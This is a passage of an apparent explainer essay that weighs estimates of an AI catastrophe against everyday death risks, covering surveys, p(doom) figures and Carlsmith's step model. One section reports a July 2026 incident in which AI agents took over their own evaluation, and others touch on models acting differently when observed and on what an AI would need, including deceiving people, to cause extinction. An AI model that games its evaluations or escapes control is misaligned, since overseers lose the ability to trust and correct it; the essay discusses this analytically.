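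The Commission partly rejected the study in January 1979, about two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that the study's reputation later recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the important dangers, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the Commission was paying too little attention to these dangers.

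So the study seems to have been better at ranking the ways a reactor could fail than at estimating the total risk. Errors that affect every failure path similarly partly cancel out in a ranking, but not when we compare a calculated risk with one based on counted deaths, such as the risk from lightning or heart disease. Any comparison between an AI catastrophe and heart disease has the same problem, and anyone making it lacks even the kind of records that Rasmussen's team had for pump and valve failures.

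### How astronomers lowered the risk from asteroids

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that the average American had a one in 20,000 chance of dying because of an asteroid or comet impact, about the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash. Most of the risk came from impacts so large and rare that recorded history contains none. An impact every 500,000 years that killed a quarter of humanity gives a similar answer:

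yearly chance of death = 1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 2 million

lifetime chance of death = 79 years × 1 in 2 million = about 1 in 25,000

Chapman and Morrison gave a range from one in 3,000 to one in 250,000. Much of the uncertainty was about how large an impact must be to ruin harvests worldwide.

Astronomers could reduce the other main uncertainty by looking for the asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of those near Earth that were at least a kilometre wide, and it had done so by 2011. None of the ones it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. By 2010 the US National Research Council put the average toll from impacts at 91 deaths a year worldwide, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per lifetime. Broad and Metz reported in September 2026 that NASA considered the risk of an impact threatening human existence this century to be essentially zero (*AI could possibly end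 humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*).

The long-run rate of impacts did not change. Chapman and Morrison had to treat the coming century as average, but later astronomers could check the orbits of most of the dangerous objects.

No survey can do the same for AI, since the systems that worry Christiano don't exist yet. Testing models before release is the closest equivalent, but a safe result for one model is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe. Unlike an asteroid, a model may also behave differently when it is being observed.

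### The 2016 comparison with car crashes

In April 2016 The Atlantic wrote that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, published by the Global Challenges Foundation. Geier (2016) explained the arithmetic in Fortune, in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*. An American had a one in 9,395 chance of dying in a crash each year, while the yearly chance of human extinction was supposedly 0.1%, which adds up to 9.5% over a century.

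Geier also converted the crash figure to a lifetime chance of one in 120 and gave this as 1.2%, but it is 0.83%. The error made crashes look more dangerous, so it didn't create the startling result. An annual chance of 0.1% is about nine times an annual chance of one in 9,395, so the claim follows if the 0.1% is right.

The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government. The economist Nicholas Stern had to decide how much less to value benefits in the distant future than benefits today. He wanted to discount future benefits only for the possibility that nobody would be alive to enjoy them, so he assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, without trying to estimate the real chance.

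A critic on Tumblr pointed this out, and a correction to the report came out within days. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman traces the error from one publication to the next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The report's main text said that Stern had "suggested" the figure, which was technically true. But a large pull-quote called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic took it as one. The magazine revised its article and added a note, but the note misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance", ten times too high.

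The correction showed that the claim had no evidence behind it, though it could still be true. Extinction would be as likely as a car crash to kill an American if its probability were one in 9,395 a year, or a little over 1% per century. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) acknowledged that Stern's number was an assumption, but replied that scholars who had studied the evidence usually gave figures above 9.5% per century. It cited a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference, which gave 19%. But that survey collected people's judgements, which can't be checked against deaths as the road figures can.

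Sandman also notes that the report defined a global catastrophe as killing at least 10% of people. He thinks the comparison was cautious in that respect, because such events must be more likely than extinction. Including them would raise the average person's risk, but only in proportion to how many people they kill. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity adds as much to that risk as a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

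### Leigh's "fifteen times more likely"

The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2021) made a similar comparison in *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, using a one-in-six chance that humanity is wiped out this century. According to a summary of the book, the typical Australian would then be 15 times more likely to die in such a catastrophe than in a car crash. The publisher's description of the paperback (Leigh, 2024) gives the same multiple for Americans and puts a typical US resident's chance of dying in a catastrophe at one in six.

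Ord's one in six is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave many survivors. It also covers a century, longer than most people alive today will live. If the risk were constant, a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left would have roughly a 7% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, even if it killed everyone. The multiple also can't be 15 for both countries, because Australians are only about a third as likely as Americans to die on the road.

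Converting both figures to yearly risks makes them comparable. A one-in-six risk per century is 0.182% a year, and the US road death rate in 2023 was 0.0134%.

| Average share of people killed in an existential catastrophe | Yearly chance of death | Multiple of the US road risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.182% | 13.6 |
| 50% | 0.091% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 0.018% | 1.4 |

If Ord's estimate is right, existential catastrophes are a greater danger to the average American than car crashes as long as they kill more than about 7% of people on average. The mistake about definitions therefore invalidates Leigh's multiple of 15 but not his broader claim. If the true risk were a third of Ord's estimate, which he considers possible, and half of people died, existential catastrophes would still be about twice as dangerous as car crashes.

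Even if every existential catastrophe killed everybody, Ord's one-in-six estimate would give a yearly risk of death slightly below the US death rate from heart disease.

In a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, Leigh still treated extinction and existential catastrophe as interchangeable. He defined extinction as the loss of the whole species and gave its probability as Ord's one in six. Later he described the same figure as the chance of an existential catastrophe.

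### Dread, control and choice

Many people object to ranking dangers by expected deaths. In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues began asking people to rate the risks of activities and technologies. Experts' ratings corresponded closely to the number of deaths each activity or technology caused in a year. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th.

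Members of the public who rated nuclear power as very risky still thought it killed few people in an ordinary year, so they weren't simply overestimating the number of deaths. But they could imagine a disastrous year in which it killed a great many. Slovic found that perceived risk rose with *dread*, the sense that a danger is catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfair. People also tended to treat new and poorly understood technologies differently from familiar ones. Unlike heart disease, which has few of these features, an AI takeover has nearly all of them.

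Starr had emphasised whether people choose a risk. Slovic and colleagues suspected that this mattered less than he thought, because many of the risks imposed on people are also unfair or potentially catastrophic. Still, choice and control let people lower their own risk. A driver can slow down, wear a seat belt or stay at home, and a smoker can quit. An ordinary person can do very little to avoid an AI takeover, so it is harder for them to get their own risk below the average.

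Sandman illustrates the dislike of catastrophes with two hazards. The first kills 50 anonymous people across the United States every year. The second has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade, so its expected toll is also 50 deaths a year. He expects the public to tolerate the first and reject the second.

But the two hazards are far from equal for the people who live in that neighbourhood. The second gives each resident a 10% chance of death over ten years, or 1.05% a year, while the first gives the average American a yearly risk of about one in seven million. People could prefer to prevent the second hazard because they think it's unfair, even if they didn't mind how many died at once.

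A better test would give everyone in the world the same 0.1% risk of death each year. In one version, people die independently, so about eight million die each year. In the other, there is a 0.1% chance each year that everybody dies. A person who cares only about their own survival should be indifferent between the two, but there are good reasons to think the second is worse. When people die independently, survivors can run hospitals, raise orphaned children and fix what went wrong. Extinction also prevents all future lives, which Leigh's lecture treats as the main economic difference between extinction and other disasters.

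Some safety rules give extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Dutch guidelines for dangerous industrial sites have required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely. A rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely. In Clauset's data on recorded wars, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare, which is far short of the Dutch standard.

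These arguments, including the one that dread can make a death matter more, are good reasons for a government to spend more on preventing catastrophes than expected deaths alone would justify. But they don't change what is most likely to kill a particular person.

### Misjudging unfamiliar dangers

People's fears are also often mistaken. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz. For example, he said, people wrongly see flying as more dangerous than driving. He said AI causes widespread concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it.

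The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi similarly argued in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that society often gives too much weight to vivid but unlikely dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and poor diet. By their reasoning, a government that followed public fear would often save fewer lives than it could.

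This is a good argument for counting expected deaths but a weaker one for thinking that fear of AI is exaggerated. Investigators have counted the deaths from millions of flights, so we know that people overestimate the danger of flying. No similar record exists for advanced AI. People tend to fear new things, so their fear is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, but that doesn't show that AI is safe.

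People can also underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Sandman suggests that they treat some extremely unlikely disasters as impossible, and that some people avoid thinking about a danger because it is too frightening or they can do nothing about it. Broad and Metz say scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life "low, if not zero," and then cite Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a century. If a catastrophe with that probability killed everyone, it would add about 340 micromorts a year to each person's risk of death, two and a half times the average American's yearly risk of dying on the road.

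## Where the probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from

Every probability of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement. Researchers collect these judgements in surveys and forecasting tournaments, or build them by combining estimates for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Experts sometimes just give a number when a journalist asks. The slang for such a number is *p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use it to mean the chance of human extinction this century. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether anyone would die.

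Christiano estimated several outcomes separately in *My views on "doom"*, a blog post from April 2023:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

According to Longterm Wiki, people in AI safety often cite this post. His p(doom) ranged from 11% to 46%, depending on which outcome a reader meant by "doom". The first two rows imply that most people would die in about half of takeovers. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new.

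*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. Estimates of "loss of control" are often mainly about persistence. An irreversible takeover would score very high on persistence even if everyone survived.

### Asking AI researchers

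The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how much of the 5% involves deaths.

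The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is 10.8%. The median describes the typical researcher's answer, but the mean is a better estimate of the risk if each researcher is equally likely to be right.

AI Impacts gave other respondents slightly different questions. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. Asking only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI raised it to 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have led people to give higher estimates.

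The survey's forecasts of AI progress had a similar problem. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. The median answer was 5% each time, even though language models improved enormously over those years. Perhaps the researchers had expected this progress, or perhaps people answer 5% when they think something is unlikely but too serious to dismiss.

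Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Their median estimates were 20% and 30% on two similar questions. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose such jobs. Kestin and Soares point out that self-selection can also lower estimates, since people who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid a career in building it.

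Their own survey is an extreme case of selection. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 89 audience members answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The question included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers too. An hour later, after the talk and a discussion, the median was around 70% and the mean had risen by six points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

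### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people would agree if they had time to argue. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The rest were *superforecasters*, people who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions.

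Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, and then joined mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would say and rewarded accurate predictions.

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates hardly converged. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists in existential risk in general had the highest median of all the groups, 4.75%, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* by the data journalist Shendruk (2026).

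| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, because people can't control AI | None | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
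| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed unimpeded | None | About 50% |

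The tournament's figures are the most useful in the table for estimating a person's chance of death, because the tournament defined each disaster by how many people it kills. Both groups considered a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity several times as likely as extinction.

We can't tell from the results so far whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts about 2100. Superforecasters have the better general record, but their record on AI is poor. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions that year and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that people's accuracy had almost no relation to how worried they were about extinction.

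In a follow-up study in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had started. The sceptics' estimate rose to 30%, and the worried group's to 40%, when the question covered 1,000 years and a broader list of terrible outcomes. Much of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would change the world.

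The tournament's organisers also found that the form of a question can matter more than who answers it. Members of the public who gave percentages put the chance that AI would cause extinction at a few per cent. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as deaths from lightning and answered in the form "1 in …", gave a median of around one in tens of millions. Experts think more about such questions, and the form may affect their answers less. But a difference that large suggests that many people who write "2%" mean only that the chance is small.

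On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the estimated probability of human extinction by 2100 has usually been a few per cent or less. Users can only receive points for this question if humanity survives, so lower forecasts earn more. A user who wanted points would do best to enter zero, even if they privately believed the risk was 10%.

### Personal estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a post by Evan Hubinger brought p(doom) to a much larger public. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was responding to a colleague's resignation. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave his own estimate of the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

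Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He had earlier put the risk at 10% to 20%, and has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

Other estimates that people quote alongside Hubinger's are not about extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave 20% within a year. Webtekno reports that he meant the chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible, whether through death, enslavement, or side effects such as biological weapons and major wars.

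| Person or group | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Shlegeris | Autumn 2026 | Normal life becomes impossible | 1 year | 20% |
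| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| MIRI's research leaders | Undated | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively soon | None | Over 90% |

The last row comes from MIRI's *The Problem*. It is conditional on weak government action, so it is a forecast only if we assume governments will do little.

People who repeat these estimates can easily change the period or the outcome they cover. Shendruk, for example, changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, but over four years it is 2.6% a year. She also defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction but includes Amodei's 10–25%, although his phrase "really, really badly" could cover outcomes other than extinction.

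Christiano's figure for the next year more than doubled in about two months. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano gave the new figure on a podcast in November and thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems within about a month. He also cited work by Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months.

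We can work out how strong that evidence would have to be. Bayes' rule says how much a new observation should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a takeover is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Moving from a 4% risk (odds of 4 to 96) to a 10% risk (odds of 10 to 90) requires evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely in a world heading for a takeover within a year as in a world that isn't. That ratio seems plausible for a real doubling in the speed of progress. But Mowshowitz thought METR's report only confirmed what existing trends and company staff had suggested, and expected evidence shouldn't change an estimate much. Christiano offered both numbers as rough beliefs, so some of the increase may be the day-to-day variation he described in 2023.

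### Multiplying the steps

An intuitive estimate of the risk of extinction is hard to examine. Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore splits the question into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level, at a feasible cost | 65% |
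| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = about 5%

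Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022. Neither the earlier total nor the new one is a probability of death, because the fifth step is about losing power, and he didn't add a step for how many people would die.

The main benefit of this method is that people can see where they disagree. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work. These range from 2027 to 2047, so Carlsmith's 65% for the first step now looks low. But raising it to 95% only increases the total from 5% to 7.5%. A much higher total also requires more pessimism about alignment or about people's ability to recover from early failures.

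The total is very sensitive to small changes in the steps. Making every step ten percentage points less likely lowers it to 1.6%, while making every step ten points more likely (with the last one at 100%) raises it to 13%. Nobody can judge such steps to within ten points. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the report's argument reached totals from 0.00002% to over 77%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that estimating a probability by splitting a question into many steps tends to give too low a number. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. People often forget that if the first nine steps have happened, the world is already going badly, and the tenth is more likely than it seems today. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster, whose probabilities would add to the total.

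We can also estimate the risk by listing the protections that would all have to fail. Suppose humanity survives if AI progress stalls, if governments ban dangerous systems, if AI systems turn out to be well-behaved, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that aren't. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all four fail about 66% of the time. These figures are correct only if the protections fail independently, which Rasmussen's team wrongly assumed about reactor pumps. A race between companies could weaken several protections at once, so the real chance that all four fail could be higher.

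Both methods still depend on judgement for every number. *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference, shows how to build such an estimate so that listeners can make their own without deferring to experts. That may be the best use of these calculations, since they are better at revealing the reasons for an opinion than at making it accurate.

### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

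The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over their own evaluation, is the most direct evidence so far about some of Carlsmith's steps. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano says recent public evidence suggests that AI seeking power to get a better score is more than a theory, which a sceptic could have doubted before incidents like this.

How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising it would be in a safe world. Someone who had put the risk of takeover at 5% should raise it to about 14% if they think such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in a safe one. If they think badly secured tests would produce break-ins in almost any world, so that the break-in is only 1.2 times as likely, they should raise it to about 6%.

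The incident also fell far short of Carlsmith's fourth step, which requires over $1 trillion of damage. It is weak evidence about the fifth step, because people regained control and the agents weren't trying to keep it permanently. It doesn't show how many people a takeover would kill. We also can't estimate a yearly rate by counting incidents, as we can with plane crashes, because future models will be more capable and people will guard them differently.

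According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published before the break-in, concluded that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The break-in doesn't refute this, but it suggests that these systems have some of the skills they would need to do so.

The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman is more hopeful. In his interview with Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of dangerous systems. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction," he says. The break-in fits this view, since it did little lasting damage and led people to examine more closely how companies control their agents.

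But Korman's argument works only if later failures are also small enough to recover from. Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt Christiano's claim that a similar incident with a much more capable model could snowball, and he sees this as a main point of disagreement, which a break-in by today's models can't settle. Korman's view is also compatible with disasters that kill a great many people before anyone stops them.

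### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Most of these estimates assume that a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, led a team that tested this assumption. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which Vermeer wrote in May 2025, describes how the team examined whether an AI could succeed using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want to. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

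RAND researchers concluded that even firing all 12,000 or so of the world's nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They considered a pandemic a plausible way to cause extinction, but thought it would be very hard for one to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. According to RAND's full report, an AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control important physical systems, get people to help it or deceive them, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

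This is a good reason to lower estimates of extinction risk, especially over a short period, but it makes little difference to a person's own chance of dying. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of people, humanity might recover, but a random person would almost certainly be dead. Marcus's doubts about near-term extinction also make little difference to that personal risk. The tournament's figures for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity are more relevant to it because they include disasters that leave survivors, and they are several times higher than its figures for extinction.

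Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether superintelligence was coming at all. In 2016 he asked leading AI researchers when it would arrive, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied said it was more than 25 years away or would never happen. The survey was a reasonable answer to claims that experts expected superintelligence soon, but it covered timing, not danger. AI has since progressed much faster than most researchers expected, so the survey is now poor evidence about the next few decades.

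### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, a physicist can calculate from a tested theory, and a forecaster can point to a record of good judgement. They argue that forecasts of AI extinction cannot be justified in any of these ways.

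Past cases don't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the estimate depends on which cases we choose. The risk looks tiny if we compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, but large if we compare it with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones. There is no objective way to choose between these comparisons. Theory doesn't establish the probability either, since Carlsmith's steps organise judgements without testing them. Christiano conceded both points in Toronto.

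The lack of a record is hard to fix because the usual scoring methods barely penalise mistakes about rare events. The widely used Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a mistaken forecast adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the true probability. Saying 1% when the truth is one in 10,000 exaggerates the risk a hundredfold, but it adds only about a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60% when the truth is 50%. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be far off about the probability of extinction.

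Shendruk goes further and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Averaging removes some errors that people make independently, but it can't remove errors they share, and people who read the same books and work at the same few companies probably share many. A company could profit from a true warning, so showing that someone benefits from the talk doesn't show that it is wrong.

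Unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high, which critics of these estimates sometimes forget. A lack of good grounds for saying the risk is 10% doesn't show that it is 0.1%. LeCun, a prominent sceptic who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but still says AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. That comparison is also an estimate, and it needs as much support as Hubinger's estimate does.

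An estimate of 1%, however, can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by up to 99, so even a small chance that the pessimists are right raises the average a lot. On the other hand, people can imagine far more disasters than ever happen, and those who speak publicly about AI risk tend to be worried about it, so estimates may be too high. We don't know which of these considerations is stronger.

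Another reply is that governments have to decide what to do, and their decisions imply a probability even if they refuse to give one. Suppose a safety rule would use up money that could otherwise save 8,200 lives, but would prevent an AI catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people. If we count only expected deaths, the rule is worth having when the chance of catastrophe is more than one in a million. A government that rejects the rule because it expects more deaths with it than without it is acting as if the chance were lower.

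This reply is half right. A decision reveals only whether someone's estimate is above or below the *break-even probability*, and often that is all they need to know. Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify spending heavily on AI safety, so a government could accept their conclusion without choosing between 1% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also support precautions that make sense at any level of risk. They object to using these numbers to justify costly restrictions, which would be warranted if the risk were 10% but not if it were one in a million.

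The size of the probability matters when comparing AI with other causes of death. Christiano's claim about his audience requires the risk to be large, not just non-negligible. But someone who rejects every estimate as baseless can't use the lack of evidence to rank AI below cancer, and needs a separate argument that the risk is small.

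## Comparing AI with cancer and heart disease, step by step

In 2022 a 23-year-old British man, writing under a pseudonym, calculated how likely AI was to kill him before he turned 53. He was tired of hearing that AI safety matters only to people who care about distant generations, and wanted to show that it could matter to anyone who cares about people alive today.

He first needed a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He took it from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a probability for each future year, based on how much computing power such a system might need. The probabilities up to 2052 add up to about 47%. For the danger once AGI exists, he used Carlsmith's six steps without the first, which asks whether people can build such a system at all:

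0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%

chance that AI kills him by 2052 = 47% × 7.9% = 3.7%

British life tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying of anything else over the same 30 years. So if he did die young:

AI's share = 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

He called the 5.3% his risk from natural causes, but the tables also include accidents and suicide, so he was comparing AI with all other causes combined. He estimated that no single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, which would put the next largest risk after AI at 1.3% or less. That limit may be too low for young people, since accidents cause nearly 30% of deaths between the ages of 20 and 50 in the United States. AI would still be the largest single risk on his numbers.

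AI's share of early deaths depends a lot on the person. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the official chance of death at each age. These figures imply that a 23-year-old American man has an 8.0% chance of dying by 53, and a woman of the same age has a 4.3% chance. With the same 3.7% risk of death from AI, AI would account for 32% of early deaths for the man and 46% for the woman.

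### What the 41% leaves out

The author said the result depends heavily on counting only early deaths. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying of something else approaches 100%, while the chance of dying because of AI never exceeds 7.9%. He also warned that nearly everyone who had seriously estimated these risks belonged to the effective altruism movement and was already inclined to worry about them.

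He thought the inputs were too low. His own rough guess was a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040. Together these give at least a 12.5% chance of catastrophe by 2052, more than twice his risk from everything else. He had used the same 7.9% risk for every arrival date, although he expected the risk to be higher if AGI came soon and left less time to prepare. He had also assumed that death rates would stay the same, although medicine will probably improve.

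Commenters raised the more basic problem that Carlsmith's 7.9% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, not of death. If such a catastrophe killed half of all people on average, the author's risk of dying from AI would be 1.85%, and AI's share of early deaths would drop to 26%. Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith had since more than doubled his overall estimate, which would roughly cancel that correction.

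The calculation also left out every other kind of catastrophe. One commenter put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.39% a year, and a British person's chance of dying in it at 50%:

chance of dying in a nuclear war within 30 years = 1 − (1 − 0.0039 × 0.5)^30 = 5.7%

On those numbers, nuclear war is more dangerous to him than AI, and AI's share of early deaths falls to 25%. The author conceded the point. He had been thinking of extinction estimates, where AI usually ranks far above everything else, but he thought a future pandemic was much more likely to kill 10–50% of people than all of them.

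Some readers were also uneasy about telling young people that they might die this way. The author shared the concern but noted that a 3.7% chance is small compared with all the other risks people face over their lives.

### Comparing a guess with a count

Another commenter objected to comparing the two kinds of number, because life tables are based on counted deaths while the AI figure predicts something that has never happened. If the 3.7% were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, AI's share of early deaths could be anywhere from 6.5% to 87%, and the commenter thought even that range was far too narrow.

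The author had two replies. The first was that life tables are forecasts too, because they rely on today's death rates continuing for decades, without new pandemics, wars or medical breakthroughs. This is true, but the errors differ greatly in size. COVID-19 raised the age-adjusted US death rate to about a fifth above its 2024 level, which is far smaller than a factor of ten.

His second reply, that being unsure about a number doesn't make it too high, was better. Until we have reason to lower the number, it remains our best estimate. As with reactor accidents, the possibility of a much higher risk also pulls the average up. If the true risk from AI were equally likely to be 0.37%, 3.7% or 37%, the average would be 13.7%, well above the 5.3% for everything else. But one in three is a high probability to give the 37% figure, which would require a 79% chance of catastrophe once AGI arrived.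 Someone who thought 37% was very unlikely would get a much lower average.

So the 41% figure is too uncertain to show that AI is his most likely cause of early death, but that uncertainty alone doesn't justify ranking AI below cancer.

### Hodgeson's 30%

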